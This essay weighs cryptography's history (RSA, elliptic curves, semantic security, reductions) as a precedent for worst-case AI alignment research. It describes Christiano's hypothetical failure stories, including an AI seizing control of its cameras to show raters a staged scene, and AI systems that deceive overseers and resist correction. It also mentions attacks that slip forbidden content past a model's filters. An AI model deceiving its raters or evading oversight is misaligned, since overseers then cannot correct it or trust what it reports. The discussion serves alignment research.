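# Cryptography and Provable Security as a Precedent for Worst-Case Alignment Research

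## The argument from cryptography and the ideas it uses

Cryptography is the study of how to keep information secret and genuine when someone is trying to read, alter or forge it. Its methods protect card payments, private messages and software updates. Cryptographers worked out many of the underlying ideas with pen and paper, some of them long before any product used them. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It is a younger field, and researchers disagree about how to approach it. Many run experiments on current models. A smaller group uses mathematics and conceptual analysis to look for methods that would work even in the worst situation anyone can describe.

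Members of that smaller group often hear that their work is slow and has little to show. One reply points to cryptography, and as an argument it runs roughly like this:

1. Research that began with theory and assumed a hostile opponent succeeded in cryptography.
2. Alignment resembles cryptography in the respects that made this research succeed.

Therefore, worst-case alignment theory deserves patience and funding, even if it goes years without producing anything developers can use.

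Some people add the example of number theory, which mathematicians pursued for centuries before public-key encryption gave it a practical use. With or without this example, the argument is an analogy, so it can make its conclusion more likely but cannot establish it. How much it helps depends on details of both fields, which take some vocabulary to describe.

### Learned systems, worst cases and adversaries

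A programmer could write a spam filter by hand, with a rule that blocks any message containing "you have won". Most filters today are instead learned from data. The developer collects many messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs mostly match those labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, so the developer can print every number in the program and still not know why it blocked a letter from the bank. This is part of why alignment is hard. A chatbot trained on users' ratings might learn to be helpful or to flatter, since both earn good ratings, and the ratings alone do not determine which.

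If the drive to the airport takes forty minutes on an ordinary morning and three hours when the bridge closes, forty minutes is roughly the average case and three hours is the worst case. More exactly, if c(x) measures how bad the outcome is on input x, the worst case is the maximum of c(x) over all inputs, and the average case is the expected value of c(x) when x is drawn at random from a stated distribution. The maximum is never below the average, so a method that is good enough in the worst case is also good enough on average under any distribution, but the reverse does not hold.

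Worst-case analysis can also mislead. The simplex method, a standard procedure for problems such as assigning trucks to deliveries at the lowest cost, runs fast in practice, but theorists can construct inputs on which its running time grows exponentially. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained that these inputs are so isolated that a little random noise in the numbers eliminates them, which means a company scheduling trucks can ignore them.

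A company with an enemy can't rely on its weaknesses being rare, because the enemy can look for them. If a house has nineteen locked windows and one open one, a burglar who tries a single window at random gets in one time in twenty, but a burglar who checks them all first gets in every time. Cryptographers call such an attacker the adversary, and they describe her before they design anything. *Cryptography and AI*, a set of 2025 lecture slides by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, lists the adversary's access, her goals and the measure of her success as the things they need to specify. For a message sent from a café, they might specify that she can read everything on the café's network, wants to know what the message says, and succeeds if she can tell a "yes" from a "no". Cryptographers assume there is a spy in every café, though nobody believes it, because a method that works against a permanent spy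 also works against an occasional one, and because the assumption is simple to reason with.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, for example, compares the thinking needed for alignment to that needed for security engineering. Security engineers face intelligent people who will look for any flaw in a defence, while alignment researchers face a system that may be smarter than its makers and may find unforeseen ways of pursuing its objective.

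### Problems that are hard to solve

An adversary with unlimited computing power could break nearly all encryption in everyday use by trying every key, so cryptographers settle for security against efficient algorithms. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and theorists call it efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Long multiplication is efficient because multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit multiplications. For two 300-digit numbers, that is about 90,000, which a phone can do in well under a second. Trying every combination of a lock is not efficient, since each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. At a billion tries per second, it takes one second to try every nine-digit code and about three thousand years to try every twenty-digit code.

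A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. Anyone can work out that 53 × 61 = 3,233. Going from 3,233 back to 53 and 61 takes some trial and error, and when the two primes have several hundred digits each, no publicly known method for ordinary computers finishes in a useful time. In the formal definition, a function f is one-way if it meets two conditions:

- An efficient algorithm computes f(x) from x.
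- Every efficient algorithm that receives f(x), for an x drawn at random, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f sends to the same value. ("Negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the length of x.)

The definition is worst-case about the attacker, who may use any efficient algorithm, and average-case about x. This suits cryptography because whoever sets up the system can pick the key at random.

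Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so cryptographers work from hardness assumptions, which are unproven claims that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. RSA, a public-key encryption scheme widely used on the internet, is safe only if factoring large numbers is hard, and the main reason to believe it is hard is that many able people have tried and failed to find a fast method. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog in July, thought this an excellent moment for AI systems to get good at codebreaking. The internet is moving from RSA and related schemes to newer ones that rest on different problems, and he thought that, in the best case, many attacks by AI systems would leave people with real confidence that those problems are hard. He made an exception for the case in which AI systems undermine all the hard problems at once.

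### Christiano's search for a method without a failure story

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, set out the worst-case approach in 2021. He wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, meaning an AI system that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts that nobody yet knows, such as what large neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano aimed for a training method for which he could tell no plausible story ending in egregious misalignment, whatever those facts turn out to be. The method also had to be competitive, so that developers would not fall behind by using it.

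He granted that this standard may be impossible to meet, but thought it could be easier to work towards than a lower one. Thinking of one story in which a method fails is often quicker than finding out how the method behaves in practice, so a researcher can assess many ideas quickly. Researchers can also use simple or extreme toy cases, since the method should work in those too. A method that works in a very wide range of imagined cases has a good chance of working on future AI systems whose design and arrival date nobody can predict.

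The work alternates between proposing a method and breaking it, a routine that alignment researchers later turned into an explicit game between a builder and a breaker. For example, a system might learn to predict what its cameras will record after any given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would be rated highly.

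In Christiano's failure story, the predictive model captures more about the world than the raters understand. One possible plan gains control of the cameras through steps no rater would notice, then uses them to show a staged scene. That scene can look much better than anything that could really happen, so the search settles on that plan. Christiano could find no contradiction in this story, and that was enough for him to drop the method and look for another, though he did not claim that the failure was certain or that he knew when it would happen.

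An obvious repair is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. He described a case where this would also fail. The predictive model may come from a search over possible models of physics that is too large to split into pieces an assistant could redo. The assistants then cannot find out what the model encodes about events off camera, so they cannot point out what the raters missed there.

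Sometimes a story about how a proposal could fail turns out to be impossible. Christiano imagined such a story for a later proposal, in which people would search for a model of the world that they can understand. In his story, an AI makes all its predictions by simulating atoms. This couldn't happen, because the computer would have to run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He then found a milder version that raised the same difficulty for the proposal, in which the AI's model is only lower-level or more alien than human concepts.

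Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works, in the sense that nobody can come up with a plausible story of how it fails. He said this estimate rested partly on the intuition that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in a solution or a clear picture of why there is none. He expected the case for such a strategy to consist of convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break them, rather than a proof of safety. He also tentatively put the chance that no big theoretical insight is coming, and that only empirical work matters, at about 50%. He therefore wanted theory and experiment to proceed side by side, and expected the applied effort to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical effort even if the theory went well.

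Christiano offered cryptography as an example of this way of working going well. Theorists usually define a worst case exactly, for example as the network on which a route-finding program runs slowest. Christiano's stories are far less exact, but he pointed out that cryptography began in much the same condition. Its early researchers told stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned them into formal definitions such as semantic security. The inventors of interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another of a fact by answering questions, also worked with loose notions of "cheating" before they had formal ones.

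Christiano conceded that a theorist can write down every node and link of a network, whereas nobody can write down every fact in a story about the world, so the theorist has firmer grounds for deciding what counts as a hard case. He regarded this difference as mostly a matter of degree. He added that very few people had tried his approach, so it was not clear that alignment had spent longer in the informal stage than a new field normally does. These points answer the objection that informal stories can never lead to exact definitions, but they don't show how often such stories do. Wei Dai, who knew public-key cryptography, warned him that exact concepts would be many times harder to find in alignment.

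### A cryptographer's view of machine learning

Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer, thinks that his field has a role to play in making AI trustworthy. He credits cryptographers with careful definitions, adversarial thinking and a knack for turning hard problems into useful systems, but warns that they may have to think differently. He summarizes cryptography as theory-first, adversarial and maximalistic, and machine learning as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. Because the models, goals and adversaries all differ, he expects the work to need new hard problems as well as new ideas.

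His worked example of this is image matching. Systems such as Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, turn a picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. An attacker may want two unrelated pictures to match, to frame somebody, or two near-identical pictures not to match, to evade the check. A classical way to shorten a list x of n numbers is to multiply it by a random table A with m rows, where m is smaller than n. For any two lists fixed in advance, the short versions are, after rescaling, almost exactly as far apart as the originals, except with a tiny probability.

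The guarantee, though true, does not protect against an attacker who sees A before choosing an input. Because A has fewer rows than columns, some nonzero x satisfies Ax = 0, and the attacker can find it with ordinary algebra. Multiplying A by this x gives the same result as multiplying A by the list of all zeros.

Vaikuntanathan and his co-authors repair the scheme by allowing only whole numbers within a limited range, which blocks the attack. The usual hardness assumptions were not enough to prove the repaired scheme secure, so the researchers had to conjecture that a new problem is hard. Vaikuntanathan invites his audience to try to break it. The cryptographic method therefore carried over to a component of machine learning, but the proof relies on a new assumption that few people have attacked so far. The method carried over because the researchers could define a successful attack exactly,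 as finding two inputs whose distance grows or shrinks by more than a set factor.

He has no such statement for alignment. Cryptographers have found ways to get forbidden content past the filters around a model, for instance when the model and the user share a secret key, or when the model has more computing power than the filter. He notes that these are all attacks, "but we still do not have definition(s) of alignment".

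### An exchange about cryptography's record

In their essay series Pragmatic AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued against worst-case research as the main approach. They objected to the habit of imagining an all-powerful AI and then asking for proof of complete safety. They wrote that people who defend real computer systems make attacks harder step by step rather than seek airtight guarantees, and that even RSA has not been proven unbreakable. On this view, going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe is highly valuable, and a researcher who accepts only perfection may achieve less than one who keeps reducing errors.

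A reader objected in the comments that cryptography has a good record of innovations that came from aiming at rigorous guarantees under certain assumptions, and that these have greatly improved computer security. One of the two essayists agreed that cryptography lends itself to proofs, but gave two reasons not to rely on it. First, keeping information safe involves far more than encryption. For example, a proof about an algorithm does nothing to keep the private key private. Second, theory is weaker for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, than for cryptography. The essayist cited *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, the second essay in the series, for this claim. The reader accepted both points but still wanted to know how much security would have lost without its theorists, partly because some recent alignment theory uses a very similar style of reasoning.

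Encryption can be a small part of security and still be irreplaceable. Even an office with careful staff exposes the messages it sends if its cipher is broken. Deep learning is a stronger objection to the argument from cryptography, because engineers made learned systems more capable mostly by trial and error, with little help from mathematical proofs. A defender of theory can answer that safety is different, and that this success is irrelevant if trial and error can never make a dangerous system safe. That may be right, but it replaces the argument from cryptography with the claim that only theory could work, which needs its own evidence.

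### Where the argument could fail

Cryptography's practical success gives alignment theorists a model to imitate if definitions and proofs brought it about. The precedent is much weaker if engineers had working systems first and theorists explained them afterwards, or if attackers went on breaking schemes that had proofs.

It is also unclear whether alignment is similar enough to cryptography, because alignment researchers do not always face an adversary. Worst-case reasoning suits an AI system that already works against its overseers, since the system will search for the one harmful plan they would miss. But the training process that produced the system is not an adversary in that sense. If half of the systems that training might produce were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one, and assuming the worst would overstate the danger. In addition, no learning method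 predicts well in every conceivable world, so anyone who wants a worst-case guarantee for a learned system has to choose which parts of the world to treat as hostile and which to trust.

People cite cryptography as a precedent because it worked. They seldom cite theories that clever people worked on for decades without success. Without some count of those failures, the success of cryptography is weak evidence about whether the next attempt will work.

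Alignment theory may not be finished in time. Number theorists lose nothing if a theorem goes unused for two centuries, but alignment theorists need their results before developers build the systems that the results are meant for, and they do not know when that will be. If the theory takes decades and the dangerous systems take years, the money spent on it would have done more good in experiments.

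## Number theory and public-key encryption

Number theory is the study of whole numbers, especially prime numbers. Its best-known application is public-key encryption, which lets two people who have never met send each other secret messages. According to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a U.S. Department of Defense profile of one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, this technique and digital signatures are the foundation of most security protocols regularly used on the internet. Some of the underlying mathematics is more than three hundred years old, and the people who worked it out had no application in mind.

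### Theorems without a use

In 1640 Pierre de Fermat, a French lawyer who did mathematics in his spare time, stated in a letter what is now called Fermat's little theorem. If p is a prime and a is a whole number that is not a multiple of p, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For example, if p = 7 and a = 3, then 3⁶ = 729 = 7 × 104 + 1.

The proof starts with the first six multiples of 3, which are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. Their remainders on division by 7 are 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4, which are the numbers from 1 to 6 in a different order. So the product of the six multiples, 3⁶ × 720, leaves the same remainder as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 720. Since 7 does not divide 720, the 720 cancels, and 3⁶ must leave remainder 1. The same reasoning works for every prime.

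Leonhard Euler published a generalisation in 1763 that covers any whole number n, prime or not. Let φ(n) be the count of whole numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n except 1. If a whole number a shares no factor with n except 1, then a^φ(n) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. When n is the product of two different primes p and q, φ(n) is (p − 1)(q − 1).

Nearly two centuries later, this still looked like mathematics for its own sake. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed "very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years". He described the mathematics of Fermat and Euler as almost wholly useless, and thought the 51 million or so primes below a billion were enough for an engineer.

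Hardy wrote that no mathematician would be foolish enough to regret it if number theory could relieve human suffering, though people often retell his remarks about its uselessness as a boast. He also allowed that it might become useful in time, but this happened sooner than he expected. A British intelligence agency found a use for large primes 33 years later, while working on a problem that troubled the armed forces.

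### A need without a method

The problem was how to distribute keys. In older encryption systems the sender and receiver share a secret key, so somebody has to deliver it before they can talk privately. A network of a thousand people needs 499,500 keys if every pair is to be able to talk privately.

Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed that each person have two keys. Anyone could look up the public key and use it to encrypt a message, but only the owner would have the private key that decrypts it. They required that decryption undo encryption, that both be easy to compute, that key pairs be easy to generate, and that working out the private key from the public one be infeasible.

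Diffie and Hellman had no practical example of a public-key system, and described the problem as still largely open. In one attempt, they encrypted a block of n bits by multiplying it by an n-by-n table of bits. This takes about n² steps, but an attacker can invert the table in about n³, which is only n times as much work. To make the attack a million times harder than encryption, the blocks would have to be about a million bits long. They also considered writing the encryption program so confusingly that nobody could work out how to reverse it.

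They did find a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public, using a function suggested by John Gill, a colleague at Stanford. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the prime 23 and the base 5. Alice secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶ on division by 23, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and both get remainder 2 on division by 23. Besides the prime and the base, an eavesdropper sees only 8 and 19. For large, well-chosen primes, nobody has published an efficient way to compute the shared number from what the eavesdropper sees on an ordinary computer.

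Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already done much of this work in secret. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, recalled that in the 1960s everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that secret messages required a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, although the caller and the receiver share no secret. Ellis saw that the receiver could take part in the encryption. He then proved that written messages could also be encrypted without a shared secret, using imaginary look-up tables far too large to build.

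Ellis circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970. Several ideas for a practical version failed, and he worried that some subtle law of mathematics might rule one out. He left the search to others because, he wrote, his number theory was weak. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks described a working method in a few hundred words in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973). A couple of months later Malcolm Williamson came up with another, and later found the same key exchange as Diffie and Hellman. GCHQ released the story only in December 1997 (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*).

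### How RSA works

Cocks's method was a special case of the one now called RSA, after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT. They submitted their paper, *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, in April 1977, without knowing about the work at GCHQ. The paper credits Diffie and Hellman's article with motivating their research.

With very small primes, Alice could set up her keys like this:

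1. She picks the primes p = 61 and q = 53 and multiplies them to get n = 3,233.
2. She computes φ(n) = 60 × 52 = 3,120.
3. She picks e = 17, which shares no factor with 3,120.
4. She looks for a number d such that 17 × d leaves remainder 1 on division by 3,120. Euclid's algorithm, a method more than two thousand years old, gives d = 2,753. As a check, 17 × 2,753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3,120 + 1.

Alice publishes n and e, and keeps p, q and d to herself. Suppose Bob wants to send her the number 65. He needs the remainder of 65¹⁷ on division by 3,233, and he can get it by squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder each time:

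- 65² leaves 992.
- 65⁴ leaves 1,232.
- 65⁸ leaves 1,547.
- 65¹⁶ leaves 789.
- 65¹⁷ leaves the same remainder as 789 × 65, which is 2,790.

Bob sends 2,790. Alice raises it to the power 2,753, which takes eleven squarings and four other multiplications, and the remainder is 65.

Euler's theorem explains why Alice gets Bob's number back. Raising 65 to the power 17 and then to the power 2,753 is the same as raising it to the power 46,801, which is 15 × 3,120 + 1. So she has computed the remainder of (65³¹²⁰)¹⁵ × 65 when divided by 3,233. Since 65 shares no prime factor with 3,233, 65³¹²⁰ leaves remainder 1 by the theorem. The result is therefore 1¹⁵ × 65, or 65.

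Euler's theorem doesn't apply to the 113 messages from 0 to 3,232 that are multiples of 61 or 53. Rivest and colleagues covered these by treating the two primes separately. If 61 does not divide the message M, Fermat's theorem says that M⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 61. Since 46,800 is a multiple of 60, M⁴⁶⁸⁰¹ then leaves the same remainder as M. If 61 does divide M, then M⁴⁶⁸⁰¹ and M both leave remainder 0. The same argument works for 53, because 46,800 is also a multiple of 52. The difference between M⁴⁶⁸⁰¹ and M is therefore divisible by both primes, and so by their product, 3,233.

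An eavesdropper knows 3,233, 17 and 2,790. If she can factor 3,233, she can compute d as Alice did. Factoring 3,233 is trivial, but the inventors recommended an n of about 200 digits. They estimated that the fastest factoring method they knew, at one step per microsecond, would need 3.8 billion years for a number that long. They could not prove that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring. A large quantum computer could also factor efficiently using Shor's algorithm.

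### How much of the old theory RSA needed

RSA needed very little number theory. Treating the two primes separately proves that decryption works for every message, and this proof uses only Fermat's theorem, so Euler's theorem isn't necessary. Cocks's version needed even less. The sender raises the message to the power n, the product of the primes p and q, and the receiver recovers the message from its remainders on division by p and by q. Rivest and colleagues cited a 1972 textbook for the facts they needed.

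If Fermat had never written his letter, a mathematician in the 1970s could probably have found the theorem when it was needed. The proof is short, and anyone who tabulates powers and their remainders will soon see the pattern. But mathematicians may not have known to look there. Ellis and his colleagues had a proof that a solution existed, yet went almost four years without finding a practical one. Diffie and Hellman were already using powers and remainders for their key exchange, but did not find RSA. Without a developed number theory, the search might have taken years longer, though probably not centuries.

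Rivest and colleagues wrote that since nobody knew how to prove an encryption scheme secure, the only available test was whether anyone could break it. They regarded their own scheme as already partly certified, because Fermat, Legendre and others had looked for good factoring methods over some three hundred years without success.

People with computers produced more useful evidence about factoring than early mathematicians did, much of it after RSA had given them a reason to try. Three centuries of failed attempts look like a better argument for old theory than the theorems are, because no agency could have ordered them, but the early mathematicians worked by hand and had no reason to attack 200-digit numbers. The fastest method the RSA inventors knew came from a contemporary, Richard Schroeppel, who had not yet published it. Mathematicians later developed the number field sieve, another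 major advance.

### Elliptic curves

Elliptic curves are a better example of deep mathematics whose practical use came late. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − x. Mathematicians add two points on it by drawing a line through them, finding the third point where the line meets the curve, and reflecting it across the horizontal axis. Cryptographers use the same rule with remainders on division by a large prime, which leaves a finite set of points. Adding a point to itself k times is easy even when k is enormous, but on a well-chosen curve nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover k from the result.

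Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes (2008), in *Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, wrote that researchers first studied number-theoretic questions about elliptic curves mainly for aesthetic reasons. In 1984 Hendrik Lenstra circulated a factoring method that used the curves, which inspired Neal Koblitz and, independently, Victor Miller to propose encryption based on them in 1985. Elliptic curves allow shorter keys because the best attacks on factoring and on the original key exchange break numbers down into small primes, and points on a curve do not seem to have a useful equivalent of small primes. Miller supported the claim that no such equivalent exists with an argument from the advanced theory of the curves.

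Most early encryption methods based on elliptic curves were existing methods with points on a curve in place of numbers. The deeper theory mattered more for deciding which curves were safe. Early papers often used y² = x³ − x with primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4, because its points are easy to count. In 1991 cryptographers learned that a tool called the Weil pairing made such curves much easier to attack. Ten years later Dan Boneh, Matthew Franklin and others used pairings to build new kinds of encryption, including one in which a person's email address can serve as their public key. It seems unlikely that cryptographers would have developed all of this theory from scratch just to get shorter keys.

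Koblitz and colleagues wrote that elliptic-curve cryptography took sixteen years to go from widespread mistrust to almost unquestioned acceptance. They described how the US National Security Agency helped by backing elliptic curves at a standards meeting.

### Undirected theory and directed search

RSA and elliptic curves show that theory can become useful long after people develop it. The 333-year gap between Fermat's letter and Cocks's note makes theory look slower than it was, because for most of that time there were no computers or electronic networks, so nobody needed public-key encryption. GCHQ had a method less than four years after Ellis stated the need, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman submitted theirs five months after Diffie and Hellman's article appeared.

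Neither case gives much support to worst-case research. Fermat's theorem holds for every prime, but Fermat was not imagining an opponent or asking how a system might fail. The cryptographers did think about an opponent. Diffie and Hellman listed what an attacker might have, from intercepted messages alone to the encrypted versions of any texts she chooses, and recommended testing systems against the more powerful attackers. This is evidence that adversarial thinking is useful for setting requirements, but it doesn't show that such thinking produces the mathematics that meets them.

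Complexity theorists had identified many problems that are probably hard on their worst inputs, but worst-case hardness is not enough for a cipher, which needs a problem that is hard for a typical key. One candidate was the knapsack problem, the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Cryptographers built public-key systems on it in the late 1970s, and others broke them within a few years.

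The directed search for public-key encryption went quickly, but this is weak evidence that theory aimed at one target will arrive in time. The cryptographers had a large stock of finished mathematics and an exact list of requirements, so they could quickly check whether a candidate did what they wanted, even if they could not prove it secure. Alignment researchers have the mathematics but, as Vaikuntanathan noted, no comparable definition. The cryptographers also had no deadline after which an answer would be useless.

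If number theory is a model for funding, its history supports broad funding of pure mathematics at least as much as funding of alignment theory, because nobody in 1640 could have identified the theorem that would matter. Two successes don't show how often such funding produces useful results. The history at GCHQ also suggests a cheaper approach, putting people with a well-defined problem in touch with people who know a lot of mathematics. Ellis could say exactly what he needed, but it took a colleague who knew more number theory to build it.

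## Security definitions and proofs by reduction

When Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published RSA, the only way to test it was to see whether anyone could break it. Within twenty years, cryptographers could also define exactly what an encryption scheme should achieve, and could often prove that anyone who broke a scheme could also solve a hard mathematical problem. This is the best precedent for alignment theorists in the history of cryptography, because much of the work began as pure theory and was later used in web browsers.

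### What plain RSA gives away

Suppose Alice uses the small RSA key from the previous section, n = 3,233 and e = 17, and Bob answers her question by encrypting 65 for "yes" or 66 for "no". He sends 2,790. An eavesdropper who can't factor 3,233 can still encrypt both possible answers, because the key is public. She finds that 65 gives 2,790 and 66 gives 524, so Bob said yes. A longer key doesn't help, since she needs only two encryptions, and they are as quick for her as for Bob. The same attack works whenever she can list the possible messages in advance, as with a four-digit PIN.

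A function can also be hard to undo and still leak part of its input. In the key exchange from the previous section, Alice kept the exponent 6 secret and sent 8. Anyone can calculate that 8 to the power 11 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23, which happens only when the secret exponent is even. Bob's 19, raised to the same power, leaves remainder 22, so his exponent is odd. A similar test works for very large primes.

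In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), first presented in an earlier version in 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali used this kind of leak to argue that "hard to undo" is the wrong requirement for encryption. They were interested in playing cards by telephone, where learning just the colour of a hidden card is enough to spoil the game. Richard Lipton had found that an earlier scheme for telephone poker leaked one bit about the hidden cards.

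### Secrecy as a game

They replaced the old requirement with a game. In modern notation it goes like this:

1. A challenger, who stands for the honest users, generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger flips a coin to set b to 0 or 1, encrypts the message m_b, and gives her the result.
4. She computes for as long as she likes, within the limits of an efficient algorithm, and then guesses 0 or 1.

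Her advantage measures how well she does:

Advantage = Pr[she guesses 1 when b = 1] − Pr[she guesses 1 when b = 0]

An adversary who guesses by tossing a coin has an advantage of ½ − ½ = 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. An adversary who is right 51% of the time, whichever message the challenger encrypts, has an advantage of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage.

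An adversary can always win this game against textbook RSA, the plain RSA formula. She encrypts m₀ herself and compares the result with the challenger's ciphertext, which gives her an advantage of 1. The same attack works against any public-key scheme that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext. A secure scheme must therefore allow a huge number of possible ciphertexts for each message, and the sender must pick one at random each time.

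Eavesdroppers rarely choose the messages, but a scheme that hides the difference between any two messages the adversary can find also hides whether Bob sent "yes" or "no".

Goldwasser and Micali also defined semantic security, which is closer to what people mean by secrecy. It requires that whatever an adversary can efficiently work out about a message from its encryption, she could have worked out without seeing the encryption. If Bob says "no" to 90% of questions, anyone can guess his answer correctly 90% of the time, and seeing the encrypted answer must not noticeably improve those odds. Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme that passes the game is semantically secure. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) later gave a much simpler proof that the two definitions are equivalent. The equivalence lets cryptographers use the game in their proofs and still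 claim the property users care about.

### A scheme that passes the test

Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme encrypts one bit at a time. With n = 3,233, Alice also publishes the number 2, which is never the remainder when a square is divided by 61 or by 53. To send a 0, Bob picks a random number, squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder. To send a 1, he doubles the square before dividing. If he picks 100, he sends 301 for a 0 and 602 for a 1. If he picks 70, he sends 1,667 for a 0 and 101 for a 1. Alice raises the number she receives to the power 30 and divides by 61. A remainder of 1 means that Bob sent a plain square, and a remainder of 60 means that he doubled it. For large n, nobody has published an efficient way to tell the two cases apart without knowing the factors of n, and the scheme's security depends on the assumption that no such method exists.

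For a single bit, breaking the scheme is the same as solving the squares problem. For longer messages, suppose a program can tell the encryptions of two 100-bit messages apart with an advantage of 0.5. If we change the first message into the second one bit at a time and record how often the program outputs 1 at each stage, the rate changes by 0.5 over at most 100 steps, so at least one step changes it by 0.005 or more. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit. A researcher who wants to know whether some number is a plain square can use it as the encryption of that bit, encrypt the other 99 bits herself, and run the program. Each run gives her a slight clue, and many runs give her a reliable answer. If the squares problem is hard, no efficient program of this kind exists.

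The scheme was very inefficient. With a 2,048-bit n, each bit of the message becomes 2,048 bits of ciphertext, so a 100-character message takes up about 200 kilobytes.

### Rabin's reduction

Cryptographers had proofs of this kind slightly before they had the definition. Michael Rabin proposed a relative of RSA in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (1979). In its simplest form, Bob squares his message and sends the remainder after dividing by n. Alice can take square roots because she knows the factors of n. Rabin proved that anyone else who can take them can also factor n, which nobody had proved for RSA.

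The proof supposes that somebody has a program for taking square roots, and uses it to factor 3,233:

1. Pick a random number, say 100, and square it. The remainder on division by 3,233 is 301.
2. Give 301 to the program. Four numbers below 3,233 leave 301 when squared, namely 100, 1,425, 1,808 and 3,133, and the program returns one of them.
3. If it returns 1,808, subtract 100 to get 1,708. Euclid's algorithm shows that the largest number dividing both 1,708 and 3,233 is 61, which is one of the primes. If it returns 1,425, the same steps give 53.
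4. If it returns 100 or 3,133, there is nothing to learn, so start again with a new random number.

The program receives only 301, so its answer can't depend on which of the four numbers the researcher started from. Each attempt therefore works with probability ½, and the researcher needs two attempts on average. If factoring large numbers is hard, no efficient program can take these square roots.

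*Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) describes a reduction as a wrapper that turns the attacker's program into one that solves the hard problem. The wrapper doesn't depend on how that program works, so the proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This is the method's most attractive feature for anyone who worries about an AI system finding plans its makers would miss.

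Rabin's result also covers attackers who succeed only occasionally. A program that works for one number in a thousand could be used to factor n in about 2,000 times the program's running time. He thought this mattered commercially, since a forger could use a computer to search for payment instructions that fell among the easy cases.

Even so, the squaring scheme fails the game, because an eavesdropper can square "yes" and "no" and compare the results with the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali also noticed that a program that decrypts only English sentences would let an eavesdropper read users' messages but would be useless for factoring, since the random numbers in step 1 are almost never English sentences. Rabin's theorem was correct, but it covered random numbers rather than the messages people send.

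### Concrete security

The early definitions require only that an adversary's advantage become negligible as keys grow without limit, so they do not guarantee the security of a particular 2,048-bit key. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway argued that a proof should give numbers, an approach they called concrete security. Such a proof relates the running time and success probability of an attack on the scheme to those of the resulting attack on the hard problem.

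Suppose the best attack on some hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, which cryptographers call 128 bits of security, and a reduction turns any T-step attack on a scheme into a solution of the problem that takes 2³⁰ × T steps. Then 2³⁰ × T must be at least 2¹²⁸, so T is at least 2⁹⁸. The proof guarantees only 98 bits of security for the scheme, because it doesn't exclude a 2⁹⁸-step attack, though there may not be one. Cryptographers call a reduction tight if it loses few bits. Rabin's is tight because it only doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs for each success, from a thousand to two thousand for an attacker who succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

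Some losses come from guessing. One way to sign a message with RSA is to apply a hash function, a public procedure that turns any message into a number of fixed length, and then use the private key on the result. In the original security proof, the reduction places a hard RSA problem in the hash of one message and succeeds only if the forger picks that message. If she has computed a billion hashes, this happens about one time in 2³⁰. Bellare and Rogaway designed a signature scheme called PSS, which adds random bits to each signature and has a tight proof under the same assumptions. PSS can therefore give the same guarantee with shorter keys, which makes it faster.

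Cryptographers disagree about how much a loose proof is worth. In *Another look at tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017) complain that leading researchers often fail to take large losses seriously, even for protocols of practical importance.

When the numbers are good, they tell engineers something they can use. CBC-MAC is a method for computing a short tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message. It cuts the message into blocks and feeds them one after another through a cipher such as AES, which scrambles 128 bits at a time under a secret key. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, gives a bound for messages of equal length:

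Chance of a forgery ≤ insecurity of the cipher + 2m²q²/2ⁿ

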